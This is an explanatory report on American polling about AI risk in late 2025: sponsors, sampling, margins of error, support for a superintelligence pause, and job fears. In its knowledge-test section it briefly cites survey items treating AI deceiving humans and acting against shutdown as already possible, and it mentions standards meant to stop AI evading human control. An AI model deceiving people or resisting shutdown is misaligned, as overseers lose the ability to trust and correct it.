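# Public opinion polling on AI risk, July to December 2025

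## Who polled Americans about AI in late 2025, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

In the second half of 2025, American pollsters asked the public what it feared from AI and what it wanted governments to do about it. They asked whether anyone should build superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. They also asked how AI would affect jobs and children, and whether the federal government should override states' AI laws, which is called federal preemption. Most answers were wary, but they varied a good deal. A poll reported in September found that half the country was more worried than excited about AI, while another reported in December found that half the country viewed it favorably.

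### The pollsters and their sponsors

Some of the pollsters had no policy to promote. Pew Research Center takes no policy positions. Gallup and YouGov are commercial firms that publish their own surveys and also do work for clients. The Associated Press polls with NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, under the name AP-NORC. Fox News has a Democratic firm and a Republican firm run its polls jointly.

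Other polls came from organizations with a stake in the results. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks from advanced AI, wants a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public backs it. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, wants the government to regulate the most capable AI systems and slow their development. The Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, wants legal protection for children who use AI products. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, wants tighter limits on the power of large technology companies. TechNet, a trade association for those companies and many smaller ones, wants one national set of AI rules instead of different rules in each state.

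Navigator Research is more like these groups than like Pew. Its report, *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), lists advisers from labor unions and progressive organizations. *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* (Aton, 2025) describes Navigator as a Democratic-aligned firm that focuses on message testing, which means finding out which arguments persuade people.

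A sponsor usually hires an outside firm to do the interviews, so the sponsor's interest shows mainly in which questions people hear, and in what order. For example, Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), which lists a poll's questions and overall percentages, shows that likely voters were first asked whether they trusted technology companies to prioritize safety. The questions about regulation came later, when untrustworthy companies may already have been on people's minds. The results might have been different if regulation had come first, though that doesn't make the percentages false. Pollsters without a cause have a milder version of the problem, because they don't always publish the whole questionnaire. YouGov left 63 other questions out of the published results of *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its survey of August 8–11, and 66 out of those of its second *Artificial Intelligence*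 survey (2025), of August 14–16. An outsider therefore cannot tell what respondents had been thinking about just before the published questions.

### Who answers

Pew uses a probability panel, a standing group of people whom it recruits by random sampling. It mails invitations to randomly chosen home addresses, so nearly every adult has some chance of selection, and it telephones members who don't take surveys online. YouGov and Navigator use opt-in panels, whose members signed up themselves, and then select and weight respondents to resemble the population. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports that the pollsters for Fox's November survey drew names at random from a national voter file and reached people by phone or text message.

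Even polls that recruit at random can have low response rates. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a brief on what the public wanted from government in the coming year, gives the figures for a December poll. About 24.9% of the households that NORC approached joined its panel, 78% of those stayed, and 13.5% of the members it invited completed this survey. Multiplied together, these give an overall response rate of 2.6%. Pew's equivalent figure for its AI survey is 3%.

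Every pollster therefore relies on weighting. If people without a college degree make up a smaller share of the sample than of the country, each of their answers counts for more. Weighting corrects only the imbalances that the pollster measures. YouGov weighted its August surveys by traits such as age, race, education and past vote. Pew also weights by religion, volunteering and frequency of internet use, and internet use could matter for questions about AI. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) found that 42% of people who interact with AI several times a day or more felt more concerned than excited about it, compared with 62% of those who do so less than several times a week. An online panel that attracts keen users of technology would therefore overstate how favorably Americans view AI unless the weights corrected for it. It is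 unknown whether any panel had that bias in late 2025, or how large it was.

Polls also aim to represent different groups. Pew and AP-NORC cover all adults, YouGov adult citizens, Fox and Navigator registered voters, and Demand Progress likely voters. Voters are generally older and better educated than other adults. Older people tend to be more concerned about AI, while better educated people tend to be less concerned. In Pew's survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 47% of those under 30. The share was 54% among people with a high school education or less and 43% among those with postgraduate degrees. Polling voters instead of all adults therefore probably changes the overall level of concern only a little.

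### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range of chance variation that comes from interviewing a sample instead of everyone. For a share *p* of *n* interviews, at the usual 95% level of confidence, it is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The margin of error is widest when *p* is one half, so pollsters normally publish the margin for that case. With 2,000 interviews, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/2000), or 2.2 percentage points.

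Weighting widens the true margin of error, because a sample gives less precise estimates when some answers count five times and others hardly at all. A common correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + *s*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the weights and their average is 1. YouGov interviewed 1,128 people on August 14–16, and the simple formula gives a margin of 2.9 points for a sample of that size. The weights had a standard deviation of 0.851, so the multiplier is √(1 + 0.851²), or about 1.31, which gives the 3.8 points that YouGov published. The 1,128 interviews provided about as much precision as 650 equally weighted ones.

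Some polls publish only the smaller, unadjusted margin of error. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2025) gives 2.2 points and Navigator gives 3.1 points for 1,000 interviews, both of which match the simple formula. Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult ran in December for a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, gives 2 points for 1,800 voters, although even the simple formula gives 2.3. It is much more likely that the published margins ignore weighting than that these polls needed almost none. If Navigator's weights were as uneven as YouGov's, its margin would be about 4 points.

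| Poll (2025) | Population | Recruitment | Interviews | Simple formula | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues (Pew), June 9–15 | Adults | Random addresses | 5,023 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| YouGov, August 8–11 | Adult citizens | Opt-in panel | 1,122 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| YouGov, August 14–16 | Adult citizens | Opt-in panel | 1,128 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Balara (Fox News), November 14–17 | Registered voters | Voter file | 1,005 | 3.1 | 3 |
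| Demand Progress, November 24–25 | Likely voters | Web panels | 2,257 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| AP-NORC, December 4–8 | Adults | Random households | 1,146 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Russell and colleagues (Navigator), December 4–8 | Registered voters | Opt-in panel | 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The smallest number in the last column therefore does not identify the best poll. AP-NORC's margin of 4.0 is higher than Navigator's 3.1 mainly because AP-NORC counted more of its own uncertainty. Margins for opt-in panels have a more basic problem, because the formula assumes random sampling and people who volunteer for a panel are not a random sample. A few pollsters acknowledge this. Narrative Strategies (2026) noted under one of its polls that a traditional margin "does not strictly apply" to such a sample, and offered a comparable estimate instead.

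Margins of error are also larger for subgroups. AP-NORC's is 4.0 points for all adults but 9.1 for independents. These margins don't include the effect of question wording, which was often far larger than 4 points in the 2025 AI polls.

### The general mood

Pew's September report, by Kennedy and colleagues, is the best single measure of how Americans felt about AI going into the autumn. Pew surveyed adults on June 9–15 and published the results on September 17. Half said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Another 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% were equally concerned and excited.

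Concern rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, and then barely changed, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. By this measure, the public was no more worried in 2025 than in 2023, although the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% to 47% over those two years.

Pew also asked people to rate the risks and the benefits of AI for society separately. 57% rated the risks as high or very high, while 25% rated the benefits that way. Another 41% rated the benefits as medium, so the typical respondent saw some benefit in AI but more risk. Those who saw high risks mostly had everyday dangers in mind, not a machine takeover. When Pew asked them to explain in their own words, 27% said that AI would erode human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. Another 18% mentioned false or unreliable information, 17% doubted that people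 could control AI, and 11% feared crime and other malicious uses. The 17% who worried about control amount to roughly one in ten of all adults, and they include people who complained that regulation moves too slowly.

Other polls found less pessimism, particularly about people's own lives. In YouGov's survey of August 8–11, 45% expected AI to affect society negatively and 32% positively, but the same people were about evenly split on its effects on their own lives, with 34% positive and 31% negative. Balara reported a similar gap in the November Fox News poll of registered voters, where half thought AI was a good thing in daily life but only 37% thought it was good for society in general. Each poll put both questions to the same sample, so differences in recruitment can't explain the gap. People were more comfortable with AI in their own lives than with what it might do to everyone else,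 and a headline about "views of AI" could use either result.

Navigator's December poll had the most favorable result of all. Russell and colleagues found that 49% of registered voters viewed AI favorably, including 57% of men and 41% of women. In Pew's poll, 10% were more excited than concerned. The answer options explain part of the gap. Pew offered a middle option, which 38% chose, while Navigator's question left few people in the middle. Among women, for example, 41% were favorable and 48% unfavorable, which leaves about a tenth for everything else. But the middle option can't explain the whole gap, because almost all of Pew's 38% would have had to choose the favorable side. More important, I think, the two questions measure different feelings. A person can like a chatbot that helps with email and still be more concerned than excited about AI spreading through daily life.

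The samples may have differed too. Half of Navigator's respondents said they used AI tools such as ChatGPT at least once a week, and frequent users were far more favorable toward AI than others. In YouGov's August 8–11 survey, only about 30% reported using AI tools at least weekly. Four months of growth in AI use and different question wording could explain some of the gap, but Navigator may also have reached an unusually AI-friendly set of voters.

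In the same Navigator poll, a majority of the people who liked AI also wanted more regulation to limit its possible harms. So did 60% of all respondents, including 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans.

### How much AI mattered to voters

Few Americans brought up AI unprompted. Gallup regularly asks people to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. The nearest category to AI in its results is "advancement of computers/technology". According to the trend table in Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026), less than half a percent gave an answer in that category in November 2025, and 1% did in December. In the December poll, 26% named the government or poor leadership and 19% named immigration.

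Few Americans named AI as a top issue, even when polls let them give several answers. AP-NORC (2025) let people list up to five problems for the government to work on in 2026. Among those who named at least one, 3% mentioned technology, social media or AI, which were counted as a single category, compared with 44% who mentioned immigration. When Napolitan News Service asked 2,000 voters in mid-December for the most important political issue, the share who answered technology rounded to 0%. Even when Navigator Research (2025) included AI in a list of about 22 issues, its published figures imply that only around 7% put it in their top five.

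These counts may understate AI's political importance, since a voter angry about an electricity bill will say "cost of living". Fortune (2025) reported signs of an AI backlash in the November 2025 elections, where data centers' power demand became linked to household bills and helped Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey. The backlash may be limited, though, because a majority of respondents in Navigator's December poll had heard little or nothing about new data centers.

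AI's low priority also affects the rest of the polling, because people who seldom think about an issue often have no settled opinion and form one in response to the question. A poll on AI policy can therefore find large majorities that a differently worded poll does not.

Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a March study for the climate coalition America Is All In, ranked issues by having people choose repeatedly which were more important. AI came 30th of 40, but it was gaining faster than any other issue the firm tracked. Gallup's open question showed no such rise, and in September 2026 its *Most Important Problem* series still had computers and technology at 1%.

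## Did Americans want superintelligence stopped until it was proven safe?

Most Americans said yes when pollsters asked them directly. The best-known evidence accompanied the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on October 22, 2025. The statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in". Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reported more than 1,000 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Another signatory, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, said that the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense", because it only asks for adequate safety measures.

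Public support is one of the Statement's two conditions, so the institute had a reason to measure it. The institute released a national survey with the Statement, and most of what newspapers reported that week about public opinion on superintelligence came from that survey.

### The Future of Life Institute's survey

Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel from September 29 to October 5, and published the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm describes all of the respondents as randomly selected but doesn't say what it selected them from. The published margin of error is 2.2 points.

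The firm first defined "expert-level AI" for respondents as autonomous AI that performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. It called superintelligence "superhuman AI." Respondents read that companies including Meta and OpenAI intend to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

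Respondents then rated six possible benefits of superhuman AI as reasons to develop it, and six risks as reasons not to. The benefits and risks received similar ratings. Solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it for 67% of respondents, and creating abundance was for 66%. Possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop it for 66%, as was AI that becomes impossible to control. Respondents saw a stronger case for expert-level AI, mainly because 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to build it.

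The risk ratings are less informative than they seem. All six fell between 61% and 66%, so people rated extinction about the same as risks such as a concentration of power. Another problem is that 23% called possible extinction a *bad* reason not to develop the technology. Some presumably thought the danger was far-fetched, but others may have misread the question and meant that extinction would be bad.

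The main question was how, if at all, companies should develop superhuman AI. Thirty percent of respondents said nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Bryson Gillette classed 16% as ambiguous. Another 16% were content with development under current conditions, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The remaining 4% or so were probably unsure.

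The corresponding figures for expert-level AI were 17% for "never" and 40% for waiting until it is safe. People were therefore stricter about superhuman AI only because more of them rejected it outright. (Bryson Gillette's summary says that just under one in ten were content with the development of expert-level AI, but its detailed results give 17%.)

The slides present this question after the ratings of benefits and risks. If respondents answered in that order, they had just spent several minutes on extinction and loss of control, and about as long on cures and abundance. That could have pushed their answers either way, but a later comparison suggests it didn't matter much.

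### Two different 64 percents

Two separate results in the survey are 64%. The first is the sum of the 30% and the 34% above. The second comes from a list of approaches to advanced AI, each of which respondents could support or oppose separately. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. On the same list, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed it.

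Since 64% and 73% add up to 137%, at least 37% of respondents must have supported both a pause and slow development. They may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, or they may have said yes to anything that sounded careful. The ratings don't distinguish between these explanations or show which policy people would choose if they could have only one.

There is some evidence of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. The list also included unrestricted development, and 52% of people who work in AI supported it, as did 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 39% of those who scored lowest on a test of what AI can do. But a pause was the low scorers' second most popular approach on the list, and when they had to pick a single position on superhuman AI, only 23% accepted development under current conditions. A fair number of them probably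 agreed with several incompatible proposals.

### Did people who knew more want more caution?

The test asked which of 16 things AI could already do. Among the 24% of people who got at least 12 right, 72% wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed, compared with 64% of the middle group and 49% of those who got seven or fewer right. The lowest group had only about 300 people, but the 23-point gap between it and the highest group is much too large to be due to chance.

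Part of the relationship between test scores and caution was built into the test, so it doesn't by itself show that learning about AI makes people more cautious. The test included questions about AI's ability to deceive humans and to take action against being shut down, and Bryson Gillette counted "already can" as the correct answer to both. People who believe that AI already does these things scored higher, and they also have an obvious reason to want it stopped.

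Doing well on the survey's knowledge test was associated with caution, but familiarity with AI tended to go with support for its development. Of the people content with the current development of superhuman AI, 36% claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 42% used AI tools every day. They may overrate their own understanding, have jobs that depend on AI, or simply like the products.

### What the institute claimed

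*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the launch press release under a later date, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% is everyone except the 5% who wanted companies to develop the technology as quickly as possible. Besides the 64% who wanted it stopped or delayed, it includes the 16% who were ambiguous, the 4% or so left over, and about 11% who were happy with normal business development. Someone in that last group might well favor competition between AI companies. Tegmark's figure therefore overstates the opposition by about 30 points.

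The institute also said that only the 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but its own pollster counted 16% as accepting current conditions.

News reports differed in whether they broke these figures down. Nolan's article gave only the 5%, the 64% and Tegmark's 95%, and said that 64% wanted no superintelligence until it is provably safe. All of them did want at least that, but the article left out that nearly half of them chose "never". *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, from the AI news outlet Transformer, gave the 30% and the 34% separately. Transformer also disclosed that the institute is a donor to its publisher.

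The institute believed that this was the first large public survey specifically about the development of such advanced systems. It was unusually detailed, but Verasight, a polling firm, had asked the central question two months earlier. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports Verasight's self-funded survey of 1,509 adults from July 30 to August 4. Verasight asked about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. Of those surveyed, 67% were in favor, 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure.

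Earlier polls asked about slowing AI in general. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast and 2.5% thought it was too slow. It also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 72% preferred to slow AI down and 8% preferred to speed it up.

Verasight put the proposal in a single sentence, without long descriptions of superhuman AI, and found about as much support for a pause as the Future of Life Institute did. The institute's briefing therefore probably didn't create its majority. But Verasight's question was also slanted, because it said that "some experts" had proposed the pause and didn't mention any experts who opposed it.

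### Safety against speed

Other pollsters asked about AI in general rather than superintelligence, and several made people weigh safety against something else they might want.

The highest figure came from Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with America's technological competition with other countries. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. Only 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Large majorities of both Democrats (88%) and Republicans (79%) favored the rules. In the same poll, 79% of respondents also thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. The result circulated widely in the fall, but *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge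 of and trust in AI* (Uchida, 2025) gives the interview dates as April and May, so the poll can't show any effect of what happened later in the year.

Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) includes two similar questions for Demand Progress that had quite different results. Between September 6 and 11, 76% of adults said that AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them, while 12% disagreed. When the firm asked whether more government oversight or faster AI progress was more important, only 54% chose oversight, 23% chose speed and 23% were unsure. The first question mentioned no downside to caution, whereas the second presented a tradeoff with faster progress and asked about government oversight instead of proof of safety.

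That change of wording may also explain why Gallup found 80% support for the same trade-off that got 54% in Bullfinch's poll. Gallup's respondents chose between keeping existing rules for "safety and data security" and reducing them. Bullfinch's respondents had to ask for more government, and many Americans who like safety rules don't much like the government.

Fox News framed its question around competition with other countries rather than AI progress in general. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters polled on December 12–15 favored a careful approach to manage AI's risks, while 2 in 10 favored moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want caution. This is the opposite of the age pattern in Pew's question about general concern, perhaps because the mention of China carried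 more weight with older voters.

Respondents to the Fox poll disagreed, however, about who should do the regulating, with 28% choosing the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, by contrast, international scientific organizations came first and the companies fourth. Fox's published options didn't include scientists, so people who trusted neither companies nor politicians had no obvious option to choose.

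### Hearing the other side

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tested whether people still support regulation after hearing counterarguments. From July 30 to August 7, it surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels. It gave them briefings reviewed by experts on both sides, along with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. The most relevant proposal would require AI programs to pass tests before anyone could use them for important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job.

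Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) alternates five arguments for the tests with five against. Opponents argued, for example, that such caution would hurt innovation and that companies already have good reasons not to harm their customers. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each opposing argument convincing, compared with 77% to 84% for each supporting argument. In the end, 79% favored the tests, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats, and 20% opposed them. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 81% favored them in 2024.

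This result is better evidence of a considered opinion than an answer to a simple yes-or-no question, because respondents had heard the main objections and many had found them persuasive. But some of the support was lukewarm. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% rated the proposal above 5, so at least 9% of all respondents must have favored it while finding it no better than tolerable. The survey also tested a fairly modest rule, and someone can want a bank's software checked for bias without having any view about superintelligence.

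| Poll (2025) | What respondents considered | For caution | Against | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup), April–May | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Verasight, July 30–August 4 | Pause AI that outperforms humans at most tasks | 67% | 16% | 17% |
| Program for Public Consultation, July 30–August 7 | Test AI before it makes important decisions about people | 79% | 20% | Under 1% |
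| Bullfinch Group, September 6–11 | Make companies prove safety before release | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Bullfinch Group, September 6–11 | More government oversight even if progress is slower | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| Bryson Gillette, September 29–October 5 | Slow, heavily regulated development | 73% | 12% | 15% |
| Balara (Fox News), December 12–15 | Careful development, or speed to stay ahead of China | About 80% | About 20% | None reported |

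The cautious answer was the most popular in every poll, regardless of who paid for the poll. Support for regulation also lasted into 2026. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found in July that 89% of respondents wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one.

### Did people expect a catastrophe?

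Majority support for caution doesn't mean that most Americans expected disaster. In a poll on August 14–16, YouGov asked people to pick the most likely causes of human extinction from a list, with a limit of three. Robots or AI got 16%, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). The share picking AI was 21% among people under 30 and 11% among those 65 and over. Republicans (18%) were slightly more likely than Democrats (12%) to pick it, but the gap could be due to chance or to the limit of three, since 56% of Democrats used one pick on climate change.

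The Future of Life Institute's 66% on extinction measures something else, since people can think extinction would be an excellent reason not to build a machine and also think the machine is unlikely to cause it. The institute cited a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. That is more than twice the 16% in August, but people can be concerned about a danger that isn't among their top three.

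Americans may not have agreed on whether superintelligence was coming. In the institute's survey, 67% expected companies to develop superhuman AI, and 49% expected it within five years. Three weeks later, on October 23–27, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults, and 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025). Opinion can't have changed that much in three weeks, so the difference probably came from how the surveys framed the question. The institute's respondents had just read that large companies intended to build superhuman AI, while the Yahoo/YouGov question described the opposite outcome.

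Expecting a catastrophe didn't make AI a priority either. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026 for the magazine The Argument, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

### A ban compared with what?

The clearest test of whether people wanted a ban came after the period, in an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, 2026. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. The institute described three policies and had people choose between them two at a time:

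- **No regulation.** Users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and the companies that make AI models would face no additional rules.
- **Mandatory standards.** Companies would have to build safeguards into their most advanced models, including ones to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control.
- **A ban.** Building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal for the time being, until research proved that they would be safe.

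| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| A ban or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Support for the ban fell by two thirds when the alternative was mandatory standards instead of no regulation, even though the same people were asked about it in almost the same words. Voters who want some control over AI will choose a ban over no control at all, but most of them prefer mandatory standards when those are an option. The pattern held in both parties, though Democrats were somewhat keener on the ban. 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans preferred it to no regulation, but only 26% and 18% preferred it to standards.

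The same survey found a similar effect for data centers. According to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% would ban a local data center if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would if the alternative was one with mandatory safeguards.

The institute also asked whether companies should refrain from building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, and 82% agreed. That result doesn't show that most Americans wanted superintelligence banned, since just 21% of the same sample chose the ban over standards. The ban was also broader, covering every system more powerful than today's, including many that would fall short of superintelligence. The wording of the standards matters too, because they were presented as a way to stop AI from evading human control, the main thing the 82% had asked for, without the drawbacks of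 a ban. Voters who doubted that any standard could do this could express that doubt only by choosing the ban.

Polls by Bryson Gillette and Verasight in 2025 found majorities of 64% and 67% for a pause, but neither made people choose between a pause and binding standards. These majorities probably include many people who would have been satisfied with strict rules. Two other surveys offered a milder option. In the Future of Life Institute's, 30% chose "never" when they could have chosen to wait for proof of safety, and in the AI Policy Institute's, 21% chose a ban when they could have chosen standards. The questions differ too much for a precise estimate, but they suggest that somewhere between a fifth and a third of Americans preferred a halt to a milder option.

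## What did people fear for jobs and for children who use chatbots?

Far more Americans predicted job losses from AI than saw it as a likely cause of human extinction. In YouGov's August 14–16 poll, 16% picked AI as a likely cause of extinction, while 62% thought it would destroy more jobs in the United States than it created. Another 7% thought it would create more jobs than it destroyed, 13% expected the gains and losses to be about equal, and 17% didn't know. Democrats (67%) and Republicans (63%) were about equally pessimistic about jobs.

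The same people were much less worried about their own work. Only 22% of those with a job were worried about how AI would affect it, and 72% weren't. Among everyone who hadn't retired, 35% were worried about their future careers.

### Jobs in general

Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,446 adults in the same week, from August 13 to 18 according to Quartz's *In the age of AI, most Americans fear for their jobs*. Lange and Alper reported for Reuters that 71% were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". They also noted that the jobless rate was only 4.2% in July, so people were mostly worried about the future. The 71% is compatible with YouGov's 62%, because people can more easily be concerned about something than predict it, and YouGov's respondents had to weigh lost jobs against new ones. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) adds that 61%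 wanted regulation to ensure economic stability, compared with 68% for public safety.

In a December 17–19 Morning Consult poll of 1,800 registered voters for Tech Oversight, 69% agreed that AI will "eliminate or reduce job opportunities" and about 20% disagreed. The 69% may be a little high, because people tend to agree with statements in polls. But only 39% agreed that AI will improve the economy, so voters were not simply agreeing with every statement. Nor were they rejecting every favorable one, since 60% agreed that AI will enable scientific breakthroughs.

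Some of the pessimism about jobs may have had little to do with AI. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* includes a survey of 6,265 people on December 8–9 about the cost of living. In it, 25% were confident about their financial future, and 64% thought the country was rigged for the elite. People in that mood may expect the worst from any technology that employers control. The December questions didn't mention AI, so we can't tell from them how much of the fear about jobs came from this broader discontent.

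### Did the gap between the country and oneself last?

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had found the same gap in an April poll of 1,562 adults, reached by dialing random phone numbers. Of those adults, 56% expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 21% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. The share of workers with that concern had barely changed since May 2023.

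Both fears then grew. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll of 1,397 adults on March 19–23, 2026, in which 70% expected fewer job opportunities and 30% of workers were concerned about their own job. Both increases are too large to be due to chance. The gap between the two figures widened from 35 points to 40. Generation Z, which Quinnipiac defines as people born in 1997 or later, became the most pessimistic generation about jobs in general, with 81% expecting fewer, up from 61%.

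Gallup's figures moved in the same direction. It asks workers how likely they are to lose their current job to new technology, automation, robots or AI within five years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that half said "not at all likely" in 2025, down from about 6 in 10 in 2023. Fortune (2026) reports that 15% thought it very or somewhat likely in 2025, and 18% in 2026. Both shares are lower than Quinnipiac's, probably because people can worry about losing a job without thinking it likely.

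Fox News found less pessimism in March 2026 than Quinnipiac did that month. According to Fortune, about six in ten registered voters in the Fox poll thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created over the next five years. About a third said it was too soon to tell, and some of them would probably have predicted losses if Fox hadn't offered that answer. The best evidence that fear grew is therefore Quinnipiac's pair of polls, which used the same questions and similar samples.

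Answers to questions about people's own jobs also depend on wording. In March 2026, Blue Rose found that 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year because of AI. When the firm asked about losing a job for any reason, without mentioning AI, 52% were concerned. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so the first figure should not be higher than the second. The difference is small, but with 6,594 respondents it is unlikely to be due to chance. Mentioning AI seems to have made people a bit more worried.

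### Why did so few workers fear for their own jobs?

Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac's business school, called the gap the "Workforce Paradox". But both beliefs can be right. Suppose everyone expected AI to eliminate 15% of jobs and create none. They would all say that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, yet 85% of workers could correctly expect to keep theirs. YouGov's question about the country measured only the direction of change, so its 62% includes people who expected modest losses as well as those who expected mass unemployment.

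Retired people account for little of the gap. They have no job to lose, and YouGov's respondents aged 65 and over were the most likely to predict net job losses, at 75%, but more than half of every younger group predicted them too. In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, 58% of white-collar workers and 64% of blue-collar workers expected fewer jobs, so workers were no more hopeful than the public as a whole.

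The time frame probably explains more. YouGov didn't say when the job losses would come, whereas a question about someone's current job is mostly about the next few years. If the time frame matters, polls should find that people worry more about their whole career than about their current job, and that young people worry the most about their career.

| Age | Expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates | Worried about future career | Worried about current job |
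|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 62% | 49% | 28% |
| 30–44 | 54% | 35% | 26% |
| 45–64 | 60% | 25% | 17% |
| 65 and over | 75% | Too few to report | Too few to report |

YouGov's results fit this explanation. Worry about a future career was 13 points lower than pessimism about the country among people under 30, and 35 points lower among those aged 45–64. The last column is rough because YouGov interviewed only 141 workers under 30. The first two columns include many more young people, including students and others without a job, who may be more anxious about finding work than young workers are.

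Workers might also feel safe because AI hasn't reached their workplace. YouGov published no breakdown by AI use, but Quinnipiac's 2026 poll allows a partial test. White-collar workers were more likely than blue-collar workers to use AI in their job (49% compared with 18%) and to be concerned about becoming obsolete (32% compared with 22%). Gallup also found that frequent AI use was linked to greater fear of displacement in four surveys of employed adults between 2023 and early 2026. In Gallup's 2026 figures, 23% of workers at companies that had adopted AI thought they might well lose their job to technology, compared with 18% of all workers.

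Using AI at work doesn't seem to reassure people, but use alone can't explain who was afraid. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, workers with household incomes above $200,000 used AI at work the most (62%) and were the least concerned about their jobs (21%). Among those with incomes below $50,000, 11% used it and 30% were concerned. Well-paid workers may see AI as a tool that makes them more productive, or they may be confident of finding another job.

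*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a similar finding by the Institute for Family Studies from January 2026. Of registered voters, 27% were fairly or very worried that AI would take their job within two years, and college-educated voters were less worried than others. In Quinnipiac's poll two months later, however, workers with and without a college degree were equally likely to be concerned (30%), though those without one were more often *very* concerned.

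Some of the gap may be ordinary optimism about oneself. In YouGov's other August survey, people were also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on their own lives, and that question was not about work.

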